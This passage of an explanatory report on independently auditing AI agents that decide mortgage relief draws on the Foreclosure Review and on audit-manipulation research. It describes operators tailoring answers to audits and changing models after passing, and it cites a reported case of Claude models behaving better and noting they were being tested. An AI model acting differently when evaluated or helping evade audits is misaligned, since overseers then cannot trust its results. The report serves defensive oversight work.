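The other changes were smaller. The monitor's team interviewed testers, technology staff and the person each group's head reported to, and it reviewed the corporate rules meant to protect the groups' independence. Each servicer had to confirm that an independent auditor periodically checked its records for accuracy.

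McGladrey's work took 17 people about 12,400 hours, which is a fair reason to let an internal group do the routine testing. An overseer can allow this and still control the samples.

### Consultants chosen by the companies under review

In April 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 large servicers, and later two more, to find and compensate borrowers they had financially harmed through faulty foreclosures in 2009 and 2010. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible for the resulting Independent Foreclosure Review. Each servicer had to hire an independent consultant to read a sample of its files and the file of any borrower who asked for a review. The consultants looked for mishandled loan modifications as well as wrongful foreclosures.

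The servicers proposed the consultants and the regulators approved them, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013). The Treasury Department's inspector general, a separate office from SIGTARP, found in *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* (2013) that the OCC relied heavily on the consultants' own lists of their earlier work when approving them. A consultant could review a servicer it had worked for, but it could not review its own earlier work. In May 2012 the OCC removed one firm, Allonhill, which had left some of its earlier work off its list.

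The OCC replied that a ban on all earlier work would have left too few firms able to do the job. That is plausible, but allowing some earlier work made it more important to check the consultants' reviews, and the OCC had tested few of them. It had not verified how the consultants counted the eligible loans or drew their samples. The servicers even supplied the written summaries of the OCC's weekly meetings with the consultants.

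A file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. Each consultant wrote its own questions for finding errors, and GAO learned that one used about 2,600 and another 16,000.

### How a sampling plan can decide who gets help

The regulators told the consultants to aim for 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 3 percentage points. They did not say what error rate to expect, though the sample size depends on it. With an expected error rate of 10 percent, the standard formula gives 384 files, or slightly fewer if the group of loans is small. A consultant that expects no errors can read about 100, because finding none in that many files gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 percent. The regulators had ordered the reviews because they found serious faults, yet GAO found that eight of the 14 reviews assumed an error rate of zero. Three assumed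 3 percent and three assumed 10 percent.

The plans also differed in what would prompt a wider search. GAO compared a consultant that would look further after finding one error with another that would wait for five. If the first read 100 files and the second read 370, the chance of a wider search works out as follows:

| True error rate | 100 files, search after one error | 370 files, search after five errors |
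|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 4% |
| 1% | 63% | 31% |
| 2% | 87% | 86% |
| 3% | 95% | 99% |

Where errors were rare, harmed borrowers were less likely to be found with the larger sample, even though it looks more rigorous. Both plans met the regulators' stated standard. Vague guidance is enough to explain the difference, without suspecting the consultants of favouring their clients. Still, an operator that could choose between two such plans would have good reason to prefer the larger sample.

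### Why regulators replaced the review with payments

By November 2012 the servicers had paid the consultants about $2 billion, and no borrower had received any compensation. By the end of the year, the consultants had finished about 29 percent of the 293,000 sampled files and less than 4 percent of the 408,000 that borrowers had asked them to review. That comes to roughly $20,000 for each finished file, although some of the money went to unfinished ones.

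The OCC thought the reviews would take at least another year or two. The consultants expected to charge at least another $2 billion, and early results suggested that compensation would be small by comparison. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that regulators therefore ended the reviews at 15 of the 16 servicers in 2013. Those servicers agreed to pay eligible borrowers $3.9 billion, in amounts from $300 to $125,000, and to provide $6 billion in help to prevent foreclosures.

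Borrowers as a group probably did not lose money from this. The consultants had found financial harm in 6.5 percent of the files they finished, and the OCC estimated that compensation at that rate would total $1.2 billion. Even at the highest rate for any servicer, 23.9 percent, GAO calculated a total of $3.7 billion, still less than the servicers paid. Checks also went out quickly, to about 4 million people by December 2013.

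But the size of a check no longer depended on whether the servicer had made a mistake. Staff at most of the servicers sorted borrowers into categories, such as "modification request denied", using data in the company's own systems. A borrower the servicer had wrongly refused could get the same amount as one it had rightly refused.

The regulators also missed most of what they could have learned from the review. The early error rates ranged from zero to 23.9 percent, but the consultants had used different questions and started with different files, so nobody can now tell how much of that range came from the servicers and how much from the consultants.

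### Where an operator's influence gets in

It is fair for the operator to pay for the audit, since taxpayers and investors did not cause the problem, but letting the operator also hire the auditor is dangerous. McGladrey took its instructions from the monitor, while the foreclosure consultants had contracts with the companies they were reviewing. The overseer should set the audit fee in advance, and only the overseer should be able to appoint or dismiss the auditor.

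An operator can shape the audit before anyone draws a sample by leaving abandoned applications off the list of files. The overseer can check that list against the investor's record of delinquent loans, which the operator would find harder to edit.

Records are the hardest problem, because even an auditor hired by the overseer has to work from what the operator kept. The auditor therefore needs to check those records against borrowers' own receipts and letters.

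An operator can also influence the audit's result through the definition of an error. It might propose defining an error as any departure from the agent's instructions, but then an agent that perfectly followed instructions favoring the operator would have an error rate of zero. The overseer has to judge errors against the relief rule instead, and should write down how that rule applies to common cases before seeing any results.

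### When the system under test differs from the live one

The AI agent an auditor examines may not behave like the one borrowers deal with. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent ads and had removed the ads those searches would find. The regulators saw a cleaner platform, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

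An agent can also act differently in a test without its operator's help. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that when it replayed a cybersecurity test, newer Claude models behaved better than an earlier one. They also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, but an overseer can't assume that all of it would carry over to decisions about actual borrowers.

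### Hiding which answers the auditor will check

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop a company from tailoring its answers to an audit. They consider audits that compare how often two groups, differing by a trait such as sex or race, get a favourable answer. An audit of a relief agent could instead compare loans on which the operator earns more from refusal with similar loans on which it earns more from modification.

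A company can pass an ordinary audit of this kind by changing very few answers. Suppose the auditor sends 400 files, 200 from each group, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit. The company can pass by changing two answers, because one percent of 200 is two.

Under the proposed protocol, the auditor and the company agree on a much larger set of files, say 2,000. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers with a cryptographic code that would expose any later change. The auditor then collects 400 of the answers by private information retrieval, which keeps the company from learning which ones were taken. The company therefore has to make the whole set look acceptable.

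To catch false answers, the auditor includes some files whose real answers it already knows from another source. The chance of catching at least one is:

*1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ*

Here *m* is the number of answers the company has changed, *n* is the number it gave, *k* is the number of known files and *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognize a known file. With five known files and a *q* of 0.8, two changes among 400 answers give the auditor a 2 percent chance of noticing. Under the protocol, by the paper's formula, the company would need to change 220 of the 2,000 answers to be 95 percent sure of passing. Those changes raise the auditor's chance of noticing to about 37 percent.

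Godinot and colleagues applied the formulas to models trained on three real datasets, assuming a company wanted to hide half the gap. Hiding the audited files roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. With 50 known files, the chance rose from 20 to 36 percent for sex in data on credit card defaults, and from 68 to 90 percent for race in data on criminal reoffending. For hate speech in different languages, it rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent, because the smaller group made up 8 percent of the files. These chances are calculated, and no real company tried to cheat.

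The figure of 220 also applies only to a cautious company. A company willing to risk failing could change just ten of the 2,000 answers, which would bring the gap down to the limit and let it pass about half the time. The auditor would be no more likely to notice than in the ordinary audit, since ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400. The protocol therefore works best when the penalty for failing is large enough to deter companies from taking that risk.

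An overseer of mortgage relief can use the letters that borrowers have already received as known answers. It can collect 50 letters directly from borrowers and include those borrowers' files among the 2,000. If the operator's answers for those borrowers don't match the letters, either the system under test is not the one that made the decisions or something has changed since. Before accusing anyone, the overseer should check whether the operator has recorded a new model version or prompt.

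### Answers the auditor keeps to itself

An auditor can use answers it already knows to check a company only as long as the company doesn't know them too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a company knows what the auditor will regard as plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor that relies on a public dataset has this problem.

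The paper then gives the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor accuses the company of manipulation if the company's answers are wrong more often than an honest system's. This assumes that the auditor knows roughly how accurate an honest system is.

In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' experiments with census records and celebrity photographs, companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Checking more cases helped, but in three of the four settings, a company could still hide part of the gap even when the auditor checked up to 5,000 cases. In the fourth, the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. Models that haven't been manipulated do this accurately, so false answers stood out and the gap a company could hide fell to zero.

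Much of mortgage relief is probably closer to the smiling task, because a written rule gives a clear answer for most files. An overseer who knows that a borrower qualifies can recognize a wrong refusal at once. A pattern of wrong refusals is easier to hide in uncertain files, such as those on imminent default. In either case, the overseer should keep its test files private and replace any file that the operator has seen along with its correct answer.

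### What a passed audit says about later decisions

An operator can also pass honestly and then change the agent. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could widen the gap between two groups after an audit if it had to keep only the audited answers the same:

*Possible increase ≥ (N − B) / s*

*B* is the number of files the auditor checked, *s* is the size of the larger group, and *N* is the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap. For example, if the company approves half the borrowers in each of two groups of 5,000, it could widen the gap by refusing the 2,500 approved borrowers in one group and approving the 2,500 refused borrowers in the other. *N* and *s* are then both 5,000. If the auditor checked 400 files, the gap could grow by at least (5,000 − 400) / 5,000, or 92 percentage points.

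The result describes a worst case, in which the operator can give any answer to any file and the auditor never checks again. In practice, somebody would notice if an operator refused almost everyone in one group. Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models on student, credit and criminal justice data and measured smaller increases than the formula allows. Larger audits in their experiments reduced the room for manipulation but did not remove it.

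The formula describes an audit of a model that will go on to make decisions. An audit of past decisions is much harder to evade in this way, because the operator can't take back a refusal that a borrower has already received. The operator could only falsify the record, and the borrower's letter would contradict it. An overseer should therefore test the agent before deployment but rely mainly on regular samples of its past decisions.

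### New York City's audit law

Even a legal duty to commission an audit does not guarantee that one takes place. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13.

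The other employers may not have broken the law. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing report means that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and suppliers.

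Enforcement did little to make up for this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had found one violation among the 32 companies it reviewed, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

A duty to audit relief agents should therefore cover any AI system that handles applications, so that an operator can't avoid the audit by calling its agent just an assistant.

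### A checklist for an independent audit

The overseer should write these terms into its contract before the agent goes live, because an operator has little reason to accept them once an auditor has found a problem. If money is short, the overseer should first secure control of the sample and access to borrowers' own copies of their records. Without those, even a more sophisticated test could be run on the wrong files.

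| What to settle | Arrangement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The audit covers every AI system that handles relief applications | The operator calls the agent "support only" |
| Appointment | The overseer hires the auditor, and the operator pays a fee set in advance | The auditor hopes for other work from the operator |
| Earlier work | The auditor lists its work for the operator, supplier and model developer, and the overseer asks those companies for their own lists | The lists differ |
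| List of cases | The operator submits a numbered list of all delinquent loans and decisions, and the overseer compares it with the investor's records | Loans are missing, especially abandoned applications |
| Sample | The overseer draws it after the list is final | The operator asks to replace files |
| Errors | The overseer defines them from the relief rule and states what will trigger a wider search | The operator offers its own instructions as the standard |
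| Records | The auditor gets letters and receipts directly from some borrowers | Dates or documents don't match |
| Agent | The auditor tests the live version and compares its answers with decisions already sent | The agent does better in the test than in live use |
| Test files | The overseer keeps them private and replaces any the operator has seen with their answers | Scores rise on old files but not on new ones |
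| Staff | Employees of the operator and supplier can contact the overseer anonymously | Employees don't know that the line exists |
| Findings | The auditor reports to the overseer first and publishes error rates even when the operator passes | The operator edits the draft |
| Repeat audits | The overseer samples live decisions regularly and tests again after any change to the agent | The operator cites an audit of an older version |
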